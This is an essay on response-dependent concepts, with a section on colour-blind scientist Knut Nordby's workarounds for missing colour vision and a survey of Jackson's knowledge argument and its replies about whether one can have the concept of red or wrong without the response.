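# Having a response-dependent concept without the response: colour, morality and machines that predict human reactions

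## What a response-dependent concept is, and what having one might mean

A response-dependent concept applies to a thing just when the thing would produce a certain reaction in certain people under certain conditions. The standard example is *red*. On a traditional view, a tomato is red because it would look red to people with ordinary eyesight in ordinary light. Philosophers have offered similar accounts of *delicious*, *funny*, *good* and *wrong*. The idea grew out of a much older distinction between primary and secondary qualities. A thing has its primary qualities, such as shape, no matter how anyone perceives it. John Locke took secondary qualities, such as colour, taste and smell, to be powers in things to cause sensations in perceivers.

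Philosophers disagree about whether someone or something that never has the relevant reaction can have a response-dependent concept, or can only know at second hand how other people use it. A person born blind can learn a great deal about which things are red. Someone who has never felt moral disapproval can learn which acts other people condemn, and computer programs can now predict such verdicts too.

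### The basic equation

Mark Johnston introduced the term "response-dependent" in a symposium of three papers, which Smith, Lewis and Johnston (1989) published as *Dispositional Theories of Value*. Johnston's definition, which Yates (2008) quotes in *Response-Dependence*, covers concepts that show "a conceptual dependence on or interdependence with concepts of our responses" under specified conditions. Most writers now put the idea as a schema, which the philosopher Crispin Wright named the basic equation. In one common form it runs:

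*x is C if and only if x would produce response R in subjects S under conditions K.*

C is the concept. R is the reaction, which may be a sensation, a feeling or a judgement. S are the people whose reactions count, and K are the circumstances in which they count. With "red" filled in:

*x is red if and only if x would look red to people with normal colour vision in normal daylight.*

Wright spells out K in some detail, as the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Primary and Secondary Qualities* reports: the surface is in full view, fairly still and not too far away, in the light one finds outdoors and out of shadow at noon on a cloudy summer's day. With "wrong", a simple version would be:

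*x is wrong if and only if x would produce disapproval in informed and impartial people who considered it calmly.*

Here R is disapproval, S are the informed and impartial people, and K is calm consideration. *Response-Dependence, Rigidification, and Objectivity* (1995) uses a scheme like this but leaves the beings and the conditions open. According to the paper, a full account would probably need a more complex response than disapproval.

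Because the equation concerns how people would respond, a response-dependent concept can apply to an object nobody has ever come across, as Hindriks (2006) points out in *Acceptance-dependence*. A ruby still buried in rock is red if it would look red in daylight. *Popular* is different because a song is popular only if many people actually like it. Most philosophers who accept the equation for colour also tie S to observers as they actually are. On Wright's account, tomatoes would stay red if everyone went colour-blind tomorrow, because the account uses the judgements people would make with the eyes they have now.

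Almost any concept will fit the schema if S and K are loose enough. For example, a thing is square if and only if it would look square to people who can judge shapes correctly, in conditions suited to judging them. We can know this just by thinking about it, but it reveals nothing about squareness. So Wright requires, among other things, that S and K have real content, with no "whatever it takes" clause, and that the equation still be knowable a priori, meaning by reflection on the concept and without experiment. *Square* then fails, because measurement is the final test of whether a thing is square, and we can know only from experience that careful looking mostly agrees with measurement. *Red* passes, in Wright's view, because the best judgements of normal observers settle which things are red, whereas their best judgements of shape only track something already settled.

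### From red things to people who have the concept

The equation for "red" has "red" on both sides, so it is no use as a definition for somebody who lacks the word. Menzies, in *Possibility and Conceivability*, sets out two views of what it is useful for. Johnston's is that it summarises how several concepts are related. On his view, anyone who knows when to apply "red", "looks red", "normal observer" and "normal conditions" can work out that the equation is true. Philip Pettit's is that it summarises the possession conditions of *red*, that is, what a thinker must be able to do or undergo to have the concept.

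Menzies gives two such conditions for colour. The first is that ordinary people have colour sensations, which are their main guide in applying colour words. The second is that they do not treat these sensations as infallible. When two people disagree about a colour, or one person sees it differently at different times, they look for something abnormal in the light or in the observer and discount the judgement it affected. The equation is a theorist's summary of this practice, and the people who take part in it may never have thought about normal observers. Menzies prefers Pettit's answer for this reason, since people with no training in philosophy or science plainly master colour concepts.

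On this reading, a claim about red things is a claim about people. Anyone who concludes from this that nobody without colour sensations can have the concept of red is treating three questions as one.

One question is whether redness itself depends on anybody's responses. It might be a disposition to look red, or it might be a physical feature that surfaces would have even in a world without eyes, such as the proportion of light they reflect at each wavelength. Pettit (2003), in *Looks as Powers*, assumes the physical option, partly because we want to say that a tomato looks red because it is red. If redness were only the disposition to look red, looking red would be the manifestation of that disposition, and it is hard to see how a disposition could cause its own manifestation.

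The concept could still depend on responses even if the property does not. Being water and being H2O are the same property, yet a person can have the concept of water without the concept of H2O. Similarly, "red" could stand for a pattern of reflected light, and could have come to stand for it only because that pattern makes things look red to the people who use the word. Pettit (2005), in *Response-Dependence Theories*, locates the dependence in the explanation of why the word refers to what it does. This is unusual, since Yates observes that in most of the literature, writers speak of response-dependent concepts when they are really trying to make a claim about properties.

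Neither answer settles whether each person who has the concept must have the response. Menzies's conditions concern what "ordinary subjects" experience and do. This could be a requirement on every individual, or a description of a community in which most members have the sensations and the rest get by in some other way. Pettit's account of learning the word leaves some room for the second reading. In *Looks as Powers*, a competent speaker has learned that people find out about the redness of things by observing them or from the testimony of others who have, and that colour blindness is one of the things that can make observation unreliable. A colour-blind person can know both of those things. But Pettit also holds that people come to conceive of red through its effect of making things look red to them, which sounds more like a requirement on the individual.

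### Extension, acquaintance and description

The extension of a concept is the set of things it applies to. The extension of *red* includes ripe tomatoes, fresh blood and the buried ruby. Different concepts can share an extension. The textbook example is *creature with a heart* and *creature with kidneys*, which as far as anyone knows apply to exactly the same animals. A person could therefore get the extension of *red* exactly right while using a different concept that applies to the same things.

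Bertrand Russell's distinction between knowing a thing by acquaintance and knowing it by description helps to say what that person might lack. In Russell's *Knowledge by Acquaintance and Knowledge by Description*, a person is acquainted with something when they are directly aware of it, without relying on inference or on knowledge of truths, as they are with a colour they are looking at. Being told that the shade is brown and rather dark gives them truths about the colour, but they don't know the colour itself any better: "I know the colour perfectly and completely when I see it." Someone who knows a thing only by description knows it as whatever fits that description. We know Bismarck as, say, the first Chancellor of the German Empire. We can know on good evidence that he was an astute diplomatist, but we cannot make the judgement that Bismarck could make about himself, because he was directly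 aware of himself and we are not.

By the same reasoning, someone who has never seen red can think of it as "the colour that ripe tomatoes look to sighted people". Russell would accept this as a meaningful thought. He held that we know many qualities only by description, and that such knowledge is valuable chiefly because it takes us beyond our private experience. He also held that every proposition we understand must consist wholly of things with which we are acquainted, but a description can meet that requirement as long as its own parts do. His terminology almost settles by definition that a thinker who has only the description lacks the concept, because he used "concept" for a general quality of which a person is aware. Later philosophers mostly use the word more broadly, which leaves open whether such a thinker has the concept.

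### Sorting, deferring and mastering

Part of the difficulty is that "having a concept" can mean several things. The least demanding is being able to sort things reliably, by any method. A machine on a packing line can separate red tomatoes from green ones by measuring reflected light, but few people would say it therefore has the concept *red*.

To use a word deferentially is to use it with its public meaning by relying on others who understand it better. Ball's *Consciousness and Conceptual Mastery* discusses two cases. Hilary Putnam knew nothing about elms and beeches except that they are kinds of tree. Tyler Burge imagined a patient who believes he may have arthritis in his thigh, though arthritis is a disease of the joints. If Putnam says that there is an elm in the garden, he has still said something about elms, and others can check whether it is true. The patient has a false belief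 about *arthritis*, which is why a doctor can correct it. Such cases challenge what Greenberg (2000), in *Thoughts Without Masters*, calls the achievement view, roughly that a thought involves a concept only if the thinker is disposed to satisfy some condition associated with that concept. Greenberg argues that most leading theories of mental content presuppose this view.

Full mastery of a concept is a grasp of it that does not rely on other people's grasp. The botanist has it for *elm* and the doctor for *arthritis*. The three are not successive levels, since Putnam could talk about elms without being able to pick one out, and the packing machine picks out red tomatoes without meaning anything by "red". Mastery also has several components. Ball compares it with mastery of the piano, where one player has speed but no feeling and another improvises beautifully but cannot read music, so hearing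 that a third "has not fully mastered the instrument" tells you very little about what is lacking. Mastering a concept can likewise take factual knowledge, skill in recognising instances, skill in reasoning, links to a community of speakers, and perhaps certain experiences. Saying that a blind person lacks full mastery of *red* is therefore not very informative unless we also say which component is missing and how much depends on it.

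### Ten tiles

Suppose ten tiles lie on a table in daylight, each with a raised number on it. Ines, who has normal colour vision, looks at them and puts tiles 2, 5, 6 and 9 in a box marked "red". Tom has never seen colour. He has a list of what a hundred people with normal colour vision called each tile when they saw it in daylight. Nearly all of them called 2, 5, 6 and 9 red, and almost nobody called any of the others red. Tom feels for the numbers and puts the same four tiles in the box.

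Both have the extension right for these tiles. Ines can sort an eleventh by looking at it, while Tom has to wait for the viewers. With a talking light meter and a formula that predicts from its readings what viewers will say, though, he could sort new tiles as well as she can. He may even do better, since he would still sort a tile correctly if Ines forgot she was wearing tinted glasses and put it in the wrong box.

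There is a case for Tom, because the right-hand side of the basic equation concerns the responses of normal viewers, which his list records. Ines's own experience is only a sample of one. But if Pettit is right, ordinary speakers do not identify redness through facts about normal observers. They see it and point to it, while Tom works from the theorist's description of their practice. He also depends on that practice in a way that Ines does not, because somebody had to apply "red" by looking before anyone could compile his list, and a community made up entirely of Toms would have no responses to record.

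Once Tom has the meter, the only remaining difference between him and Ines is that red things look a certain way to her and no way at all to him. That experience may be part of having the concept *red*, in which case Tom lacks the concept and has only knowledge by description of which things other people respond to. Or it may be only the usual means of acquiring and applying the concept, in which case Tom has it but acquired it in an unusual way.

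The moral version of the case uses ten cards instead of tiles, each describing something a person did. Ines reads them, feels disapproval at four, and judges those four acts wrong. Tom, who in this version has never felt disapproval of anything, picks out the same four from a list of other people's verdicts. Does he judge that the acts are wrong, or only that people call them "wrong"? Smith, in the opening paper of the 1989 symposium, says that a person can recognise a rule of etiquette and apply it correctly without embracing it or caring at all about following it. Tom may relate to the whole of morality in the same way.

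The list is also less trustworthy than it was with the tiles. Simon Blackburn objects that if everyone came to think it permissible to maltreat animals, that would not make it permissible, and everyone would have become worse. So Tom needs the verdicts of suitable judges. But Wright argues that who counts as suitable is partly a moral question, whereas one can pick out people with normal colour vision without first knowing the colour of anything. Tom would have to take the choice of judges on trust as well.

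Wright concludes that the analogy between moral values and colours fails at this point, while *Response-Dependent Realism* argues that response-dependent theories of morality have considerable resources for answering their realist critics. Philosophers still dispute whether moral properties are response-dependent, and asking in this form whether Tom has the concept *wrong* assumes that they are.

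## A colour-blind vision scientist: Knut Nordby

Tom is imaginary, but the Norwegian scientist Knut Nordby was in a similar position. He researched vision and had never seen a colour. His paper *Vision in a Complete Achromat* describes what he saw and how he coped.

The retina normally contains rods, which work in dim light, and cones, which work in daylight and make colour vision possible. As far as anyone could tell, Nordby had no cones, or too few to make a measurable difference. This condition, complete achromatopsia, also kept him from seeing fine detail and made bright light hard to bear. His brother and sister had it too, although both parents had excellent colour vision. He started out in hearing research, partly because he expected his eyesight to matter less there. Vision scientists at the University of Oslo later persuaded him to switch, having realised what a trained researcher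 without cones could contribute as an experimental subject.

Red things looked very dark grey to him, almost black, even in strong light. Blues and greens were mid-greys, and yellow was a light grey. When he sorted his toy blocks as a child, he usually put the red ones with the black and the green ones with the blue. Rods alone cannot reliably tell colours apart, because a single kind of receptor cannot distinguish a change in wavelength from a change in intensity, as Mandik (2014) explains in *What Is Visual and Phenomenal but Concerns Neither Hue Nor Shade?* A rod may respond identically to a dim light of a wavelength it absorbs well and a brighter light of a wavelength it absorbs poorly. Normal colour vision can tell such lights apart by comparing the responses of different kinds of cone.

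### The substitutes and where they failed

People who found Nordby's colour blindness entertaining used to make him name the colours of scarves, ties and tartans. In self-defence he memorised the colours of his own clothes and of other things around him. This worked as long as someone had told him the colour and he could tell which object was which. He often had to mark his socks, because dark blue and black pairs could look identical to him.

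He also picked up rules about what colour things were likely to be. Glass that looked very dark to him was usually cobalt blue, and glass that looked a bit lighter was usually bottle-green. He was judging lightness and relying on the colours glassmakers tended to use. He would presumably have misjudged deep red glass, because red also looked nearly black to him.

Nordby read traffic lights by position, with red at the top and green at the bottom. In full sunlight he often couldn't see which lamp was lit, so he followed the other pedestrians, occasionally across a red light.

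Nordby's most impressive trick was sometimes being able to read the printed plates that opticians use to test for colour blindness. Each plate shows a number in dots that differ from the background in colour. When he tilted a plate, inks of different hues reflected the light differently and showed up as duller or glossier patches, which could reveal the number. Covering the plate with glossy transparent foil stopped this from working. A few other people with his condition had shown him the same trick because they believed they had a trace of colour vision. The difference they saw between the inks did correspond to a difference in colour, but they were mistaking gloss for colour.

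The red salad bowl was a better instrument. When Nordby was about 14, he looked through a transparent red plastic bowl and saw the red pattern on the tablecloth turn nearly white. He could make the pattern change from dark to light by moving the bowl to and fro. Red plastic lets through mostly long-wavelength light, so a red patch seen through it loses much less brightness than a blue or green one. Nordby was comparing two readings of the same surface at different wavelengths, one with the bowl and one without, which is roughly what a visual system with several kinds of cone does all the time.

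So the test with the bowl depended on the light coming from the cloth itself, whereas position and gloss only happened to go with colour. The test was still crude, because one filter cannot separate all the colours and the grey that Nordby saw for a given colour changed with the lighting. He had learned about the effect of lighting at school, where the teacher put up cards with the vowels printed in red and the consonants in black. They looked the same to him until one dark autumn morning, when someone had switched on the lamps and the vowels looked dark grey. He imagined fitting strips of different filters behind the tops of his spectacle lenses so that he could find out the name of any colour without asking, but nothing came of the idea.

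Nordby's colleagues Bjørn and Ulf Stabell were once measuring his sensitivity to different wavelengths when he began to suspect that he could tell hues apart, because they seemed to lie at slightly different distances. The lenses in the apparatus might have caused this by bending different wavelengths by different amounts. To test his suspicion, Nordby tried to guess the hue of the test field by any ploy he could think of, while the brothers countered each ploy with fake or unexpected changes. By the end of the day his guesses were no better than chance. Nordby gives no count of the trials in this improvised test, but one would expect chance performance from rods alone.

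Nordby knew the physics of colour and the physiology of colour receptors thoroughly, and he had learned from art history what meanings people have attached to colours. Yet he writes that "nothing of this can help me to understand the true nature of colours". Mandik mentions that Nordby knew of Mary, the philosophers' imaginary scientist who learns everything about colour without seeing any. Nordby's remark is good evidence that expert knowledge can leave a person feeling that something is missing, but weaker evidence about what is missing. He could not compare his understanding before and after seeing red, and he knew only from other people that there was anything further to understand.

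### A colour meter that never fails

One explanation is that Nordby's methods were not good enough. Suppose an engineer had built him the device he wanted at 14. It is a talking light meter like Tom's, but it is right about every shade in every light. Foil does not affect it, and with it he would beat the Stabell brothers every time.

Smart (1959) anticipates this idea in *Sensations and Brain Processes*, remarking that a colour-blind person can reasonably assert that something is red, provided that he uses another human being as his "color meter". Nordby did this when he relied on his wife to choose colours for him. Smart took "This is red" to mean roughly that a normal observer would have trouble picking the thing out of a heap of geranium petals, but could easily pick it out of a heap of lettuce leaves. If that is what the sentence means, Nordby with his perfect meter would know exactly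 what he was claiming and would always be right, though he would still lack a certain kind of sensation. Smart accepted that colours cause sensations, which he identified with brain processes, but he explained colour words by people's ability to sort things.

Nordby's childhood gives a reason to hesitate. At five he knew a picture book by heart and would "read" it aloud, running his eyes along lines of print he couldn't make out. His parents realised this when he turned two pages at once and kept reciting. Even if he had never made that mistake, he would not have been reading. He learned to read a few years later, when he borrowed a pocket magnifier from his father, saw the letters clearly, and identified them using a sheet that showed them beside the Braille alphabet.

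The perfect meter is better than the memorised book, which was no help with any other text, because the meter works on things that nobody has ever named. But the magnifier let Nordby see the letters that other readers see, while the meter would only give him the right colour word. He would hear "red" for the tomato and "black" for the coal, but the tomato would still look dark to him, no more different from the coal than before.

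Someone can also grasp a colour concept without being able to apply it accurately. On a dark night Ines sees only with her rods and cannot tell a red coat from a black one, but nobody thinks she has lost the concept *red*. Nordby with his meter would identify colours better than she could that night, so whatever she has and he lacks cannot just be a better record of getting colours right.

Gene therapy may eventually give people with achromatopsia some colour vision. *Gene Therapy for Achromatopsia* reviews trials in which surgeons deliver a working copy of a faulty cone gene to the retina. In one trial, 6 of 23 participants showed some positive response in colour vision. If such a treatment gave someone a faint and unreliable impression of red, that person would make far more mistakes than someone with the perfect meter, but might have gained what Nordby said theory could not give him. Making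 the meter more accurate would not help to decide whether that experience is part of the concept *red*.

The word "grey" raises a similar difficulty. Nordby says, as a first approximation, that the world looked to him as a sharp black-and-white film looks to other people. Akins (2014), in *Black and white and colour*, argues that people who see only with rods probably do not see "in black and white", because human vision does not divide neatly into black-and-white and colour. Mandik goes further and argues that a person could see a mat as rectangular without seeing it as having any hue or shade. Nordby matched colours to patches on a grey scale, and other people with his condition made nearly the same matches. These matches show only which surfaces looked alike to them, so readers with normal colour vision may know Nordby's greys by description, much as he knew red.

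### When only some colours are missing

Nordby's condition is much rarer than red-green colour blindness, which affects about 8% of men and 0.5% of women in European populations, according to Allen, Quinlan and colleagues (2021) in *What is it like to be colour-blind?* Some people with red-green colour blindness, called dichromats, have only two working kinds of cone. Most have three, with one kind tuned to unusual wavelengths.

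On the standard view, a red-green dichromat sees only yellows, blues and greys. Others hold that colour-blind people see none of the colours that other people see. In *How Do Things Look to the Color-Blind?* (2010), Byrne and Hilbert take a position between these two. They argue that dichromats see pure yellow and pure blue as others do, but that an orange thing looks merely yellowish to them, without looking any particular kind of yellow. Allen and colleagues argue that colour-blind people can see red and green in good conditions.

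A 1978 experiment shows why this is hard to settle. Dorothea Jameson and Leo Hurvich asked three dichromats to order small coloured caps by similarity. All three made the usual mistakes, but two of them then named the caps' colours as well as people with normal vision do. Jameson and Hurvich concluded that these two were inferring the names from lightness, by a rule such as "if dark, then red". That would make them like Nordby with his glass. Broackes (2009) replies in *What do the colour-blind see?* that the rule is poor, since many greens are darker than many reds, and that the two correctly named even the one cap that didn't fit it. He also cites evidence that most dichromats who confuse red and green in very small patches of light can distinguish them in larger ones.

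Broackes suggests that dichromats collect information about the missing dimension over time, by moving their eyes over an object and seeing it under different lighting. Nordby did something similar with his bowl and the classroom lamps. But he had to work out the colour from what he saw, whereas Broackes thinks that in some dichromats the extra information becomes part of how the object looks.

Allen and colleagues interviewed 17 colour-blind people and found mixed evidence. When asked to name things that looked the same colour as a green sample, the participants named an average of 4.1 in 30 seconds, compared with 7.7 in a comparison group. Eleven of the 17 relied entirely on what they already knew, rather than on sight, to name green objects. One said other people had told him what colour things were: "I just repeat back what I'm told." Another said that once he had learned a thing's colour,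 it really looked that colour to him. Allen and colleagues take the interviews as a whole to count against the standard view. The case is weaker for dichromats, however, because the screening test could not distinguish them from people with milder conditions. All the participants had also learned their colour words from people who see more colours than they do.

Colour-blind people do seem to acquire almost complete knowledge of which emotions go with which colours. Jonauskaite, Camenzind and colleagues (2021), in *Colour-emotion associations in individuals with red-green colour blindness*, studied 64 colour-blind men and 66 other men in Switzerland. For each of 12 colours, the men chose which of 20 emotions they associated with it and rated how intense those emotions were. About half the men read the names of the colours, and the rest saw patches on a screen. For the main comparison, the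 researchers excluded men with borderline colour vision and calculated the share of each group that linked each colour with each emotion.

The two groups gave very similar answers. The correlation between them was 0.82 for the words and 0.80 for the patches, where 1 would be a perfect match. Both groups associated red with love and anger, and yellow with joy. Purple was the exception, with correlations close to zero, but people with normal vision also disagree about purple. The severity of a man's colour blindness did not predict his associations. The colour-blind men were somewhat less consistent between words and patches (0.74, against 0.83 for the others), which may mean that seeing the colours contributes a little.

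Jonauskaite and colleagues conclude that adults can report these associations from what they have learned through language and culture, without normal colour experience. The patches were typical examples of each colour, and the colour-blind men named them almost exactly as the others did. Someone who can tell that people call a patch red can answer "anger", whatever the patch looks like to him. These men all had some colour vision, though, so people born blind provide a stricter test of what can be learned from words alone. Saying that yellow goes with joy is also different from feeling joyful in a yellow room. And when earlier researchers asked which colours people liked, colour-blind people did differ from others, preferring yellowish colours more and bluish ones less.

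## Mary, the scientist who has never seen colour

Nordby never saw red, so he couldn't compare his understanding of it before and after seeing it. In *Epiphenomenal Qualia* (1982), the philosopher Frank Jackson imagined a scientist, Mary, who could. Mary has to investigate the world from a black-and-white room, through a black-and-white television. She is an expert on the neurophysiology of vision, and she learns every physical fact about what happens when people look at ripe tomatoes or the sky and use words such as "red" and "blue". She knows, for example, which wavelengths reach the retina from the sky, and how they eventually cause someone's vocal cords to produce the sentence "The sky is blue". Jackson asks whether she will learn anything when she leaves the room.

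Jackson thought it obvious that she does, and he used the story to attack physicalism, the view that the world is entirely physical. He first described another invented character, Fred, who sees two colours where everyone else sees only red. Fred sorts ripe tomatoes into the same two heaps every time, even if someone blindfolds him and shuffles the tomatoes between sortings. Compared with Fred, readers with normal colour vision are in roughly the position Nordby was in compared with them. Jackson argues that they could find out everything about Fred's eyes and brain and still want to know what the extra colour looks like.

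Jackson (1986), in *What Mary Didn't Know*, sets out the argument in three steps, which run roughly as follows:

1. Before she leaves the room, Mary knows every physical truth about other people.
2. She does not yet know every truth about other people, because she learns something about them when she leaves.
3. Therefore, some truths about other people are not physical truths.

"Physical" here includes everything in a completed physics, chemistry and neurophysiology, along with all the causes and effects of brain states. So Mary's library would contain Tom's list of what a hundred people called each tile and the formula for his talking light meter.

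Jackson's argument concerns other people's experiences because nobody disputes that Mary has a new experience of her own and could not have known about it beforehand. He claims that other people's experiences had a feature all along that was obvious to them but hidden from her, and that she could not have worked it out by reasoning harder from what she knew. Whether she could have imagined red doesn't matter, because he claims only that she would not have known what seeing it was like.

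Philosophers had told similar stories before. In 1925 C. D. Broad imagined an archangel who knows the exact structure of ammonia but cannot predict its smell, and in 1958 Herbert Feigl imagined a Martian who predicts human compassion without feeling any. A physicalist can simply insist that the archangel would know the smell. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Knowledge Argument Against Physicalism*, it is harder to say the same of Mary, because the physicalist must then explain why she seems to learn something when she leaves.

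Mary may have the concept *red* in her room whether or not physicalism is true. But physicalists who agree that she gains something when she first sees colour have had to say what it is, and their answers have different implications for how well she understood colour before.

### The blue banana

Daniel Dennett doubts that Mary gains anything. In *Qualia Disqualified* (1991), he gives the story a different ending, in which her captors try to trick her by making a bright blue banana the first coloured thing she sees. She immediately objects that bananas are yellow and this one is blue. Dennett thinks that people who hear Jackson's story imagine only someone who knows a great deal, because all the physical information is far too much to imagine. The person they imagine would of course learn something.

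Mary could spot the trick by using a brain scanner on herself. She knows what blue things do to a brain like hers, so she could look for the activity that goes with seeing blue. But she would get the right answer only in the way that Tom gets it from his meter, so her success would not show that she already knew how blue looks. Dennett later argued for the stronger claim that anyone who fully understood the physical facts could work out what seeing in colour is like. Beaton (2005), in *What RoboDennett still doesn't know*, replies that this argument depends on Dennett's further view that there is no fact of the matter about what subjective experience consists in.

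Mary may still have learned something even if she names the colour at once. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Qualia* describes a reply on which looking at the banana gives her many new beliefs, for example that a cloudless sky looks like *this* to other people.

Dennett would reject that description, because he denies that experiences have the special felt qualities such beliefs are supposed to be about. He describes a simple machine that compares two reds by subtracting code number 163 from code number 172, and says that people differ from it only in having far more complex dispositions. If he is right, the only thing Ines has that Tom lacks is a richer set of reactions to colour.

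### New abilities

Laurence Nemirow and David Lewis agree that Mary gains something, but they think she gains only abilities, not new information. *Postscript to "Mad Pain and Martian Pain"* (Lewis 1983) uses the example of Vegemite, a yeast spread. Lessons in chemistry and physiology will not teach you what it tastes like. Once you have tasted it, you can recognise and imagine the taste, and predict whether you would eat a second helping of Vegemite ice cream. Lewis thinks that knowing what Vegemite tastes like is simply having abilities like these. *What Experience Teaches* (Lewis 1988) lists them as the abilities to remember, imagine and recognise the experience.

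To show why lessons don't help, Lewis describes a machine with two parts. One part stores information and reasons with it. The other makes a template of any pattern it is shown and uses the template to detect that pattern later. Even with a full description of a pattern it hasn't been shown, the machine would have no template for it, because it can't make templates from descriptions. Showing it the pattern would give it a new ability but no new information, and Lewis suggests that people may work similarly. Other defenders of this reply compare Mary with someone learning to ride a bicycle, which nobody can learn from a textbook either. People don't conclude from this that cycling involves non-physical facts.

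Jackson replied by adding to the story. Suppose Mary once heard a lecture on whether we can know anything about other people's minds. When she sees a tomato, she thinks she now knows more about what other people experience. Then she remembers the lecture and worries that she is generalising wildly from one case. Her abilities stay the same while she worries, so it seems her worry must be about whether she has learned a fact.

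Earl Conee tried to describe someone who can imagine a colour without knowing what it looks like. Martha has never seen cherry red, but she is skilled at picturing shades that lie between ones she has seen. If someone tells her that cherry red is midway between burgundy and fire red, she can imagine it. Conee says that until she does, she doesn't know what it looks like. A defender of the ability reply can say that she already knows what it looks like before she imagines it.

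Coleman, in *Why the Ability Hypothesis is best forgotten*, tries to avoid this kind of stalemate. He grants that what Mary gains may be a set of abilities, and asks what it takes to acquire them. A student who knows all the mechanics of cycling still falls off on her first attempt, because she has to learn how it feels to topple and to stay upright before she can use those feelings to keep her balance. Similarly, Mary has to learn how red looks before she can remember or recognise it. If Coleman is right, the abilities depend on this knowledge, and calling her gain an ability leaves open whether she has also learned a fact, though he doesn't claim to have shown that she has.

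Jackson gave up the knowledge argument in the late 1990s and became a physicalist. In *Postscript on Qualia*, he says that one could in principle deduce "the redness of our reds" from enough physical information, though it strongly seems otherwise. He later argued that Mary's new experience represents a special property that nothing actually has, much as someone who believes in fairies represents things that don't exist. Seeing red would then teach her nothing about the world. Crane, in *The knowledge argument is an argument about knowledge*, objects that the story works equally well for someone who has never felt pain, so Jackson would have to say that pain is an illusion too. Coleman reports that Jackson also adopted the ability reply to complete his case.

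### Meeting the colour

Another account of what Mary gains draws on Russell's distinction between knowledge by acquaintance and knowledge by description. Paul Churchland objected that Jackson's argument uses "knows about" in two senses, since Mary knows her neuroscience by description and what she lacks is knowledge by acquaintance. Jackson replied that the kind of knowledge doesn't matter if there is a truth about other people that she didn't know.

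On Conee's view, Mary could know, before she leaves the room, all the facts about the quality that red things have in people's experience, including exactly when people experience it. When she leaves, she experiences the quality itself for the first time, but she learns no new fact. Conee counts this experience as a third kind of knowledge, distinct from knowing a fact and from having an ability.

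Grzankowski and Tye, in *What Acquaintance Teaches*, argue that one can know a thing in this way. Seeing London from an aeroplane isn't enough to know London, but one whiff of skunk is enough to know the smell. You can then learn more facts about the smell without knowing it any better.

But they think that acquaintance isn't enough to explain what Mary learns, and that she also needs a true answer to the question of what seeing red is like. In their version, she has worn contact lenses since birth that let her see only in black and white. She paints her own room, relying on the labels on the cans, and on her thirtieth birthday the lenses dissolve. If someone had mislabelled the cans, she might look at a green wall and think "So this is an experience of red!" She would be acquainted with green, but if she had no true thought about what it is like to see red or green, she would not know what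 either is like.

Cath (2024), in *Knowing What It Is Like*, identifies a tension between two plausible ideas about knowing what an experience is like. One is that you must have had the experience, and the other is that you must know an answer to a question. Grzankowski and Tye try to keep both. They hold that Mary could think every relevant thought before her lenses dissolved, but that a thought counts as knowing what red is like only if she bases it on her acquaintance with red.

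### An old fact under a new concept

Most physicalist philosophers prefer to say that Mary comes to know in a new way a physical fact she already knew. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of John, who is in Amsterdam, thinks he is in Venice, and has forgotten that he is John. He may still know that John is in Amsterdam. When he realises that he himself is in Amsterdam, he learns something, but he doesn't discover a further fact about anyone's location.

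Defenders of this reply say that Mary has acquired a phenomenal concept, which is a concept of a kind of experience that a person can acquire only after having that experience. David Papineau has suggested that once Mary has seen red, she can call up the experience in her imagination and use it to think about experiences of the same kind. In her room, she could think of them only through a description, such as "the brain state that ripe tomatoes cause in people". Both ways of thinking might refer to the same physical state, yet she could not reason from the description to the imagined experience. This would also explain why the physical facts *seem* to leave something out.

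David Chalmers objects that Mary's new concept must also account for the knowledge she gains, and he suspects that any concept rich enough to do so will bring in something non-physical. Other critics deny that phenomenal concepts exist, because Mary can already use colour words deferentially.

Crane thinks Mary doesn't need a new concept. She can look at a tomato and think "*that* is what red looks like", and she could already point things out in thought in the black-and-white room. Crane also dislikes the phrase "an old fact in a new way". The astronomers who discovered that the evening star is the morning star learned something new, although they had known about the planet under both names. Mary likewise learns a new truth about an experience she had already studied. Crane accepts all of Jackson's steps but denies that they threaten physicalism, because a new truth can be about something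 already known.

### Marianna and the four slides

When Mary sees her first tomato, she learns how red looks and, at the same time, that tomatoes look that way to other people. *What Mary Couldn't Know* (Nida-Rümelin 1995) separates the two discoveries by describing a woman who makes them one at a time.

Marianna also grows up in a black-and-white house. People have told her that the sky is blue and leaves are green, and she believes them. Experimenters then redecorate the house with walls and tables of every colour. Nobody teaches her the names of these colours, and she sees nothing that would reveal them, such as leaves, ripe tomatoes, realistic paintings or the sky. The experimenters show her blue, red, green and yellow slides, and ask which has the colour that normal people see when they look at the sky. Marianna has heard how beautiful the summer sky is, and she finds the red slide especially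 beautiful, so she points to that one.

Marianna would now say that the sky looks blue to people, and she would contradict anyone who said that it looks red. But she also believes that it looks to other people the way the red slide looks to her, and she would picture it as red. Nida-Rümelin concludes that Marianna believes *nonphenomenally* that the sky looks blue and *phenomenally* that it looks red. Marianna can have the nonphenomenal belief because she learned the word "blue" from people who use it and means what they mean by it. The phenomenal belief requires her to have experienced the colour it is about. In ordinary life the two kinds of belief agree, so nobody needs to distinguish them.

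Marianna finally goes outside on a sunny day and is surprised to see that the sky looks like the blue slide, not the red one. She correctly assumes that her eyesight is normal, and concludes that the sky looks that way to other people too.

Nida-Rümelin counts this as Marianna's second advance. The first came with the coloured furniture, when she became able to wonder what colour the sky looked, and to be wrong about it. Going outside then let her rule out three of the four possibilities.

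This is a problem for the ability reply, because Marianna can already remember, imagine and recognise all four colours before she goes outside. What she learns there therefore cannot consist in gaining those abilities. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Qualia* (2019) includes this objection. Lewis might answer that she already knew what seeing blue is like, and has only found out which experience people call "blue". Nida-Rümelin agrees that Marianna corrects a mistake about language, but argues that the correction also teaches her a great deal about people. For example, if she had read that things look blue to people whenever certain processes occur in their visual systems, she now knows which of her own experiences those people are having.

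The old-fact reply handles Marianna's case better, because its defenders can say that she now believes phenomenally what she already believed nonphenomenally. Nida-Rümelin leaves open whether the two beliefs have different contents or are two ways of believing the same thing.

Nida-Rümelin denies that a phenomenal belief is just one that a person expresses by pointing at a sample and saying "The sky looks like this". A blind person with an instrument for identifying colours could point to the right sample and say the same words without having the phenomenal belief. This case is very close to Tom's.

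After the redecoration, Marianna could group the ten tiles by looking at them, as Ines did. But she thinks "blue" is the word for things that look like the red slide, so she would put tiles 2, 5, 6 and 9 in the box marked "blue". Tom, who has never seen a colour, would put them in the box marked "red".

### The concept *red* before release

In her room, Mary believes that ripe tomatoes are red. She learned the word "red" from people who have seen colours, uses it for the same colour they do, and has better evidence than most of them for what she says about it. So even if she doesn't fully know what people experience when they see red, her concept of red is not necessarily incomplete.

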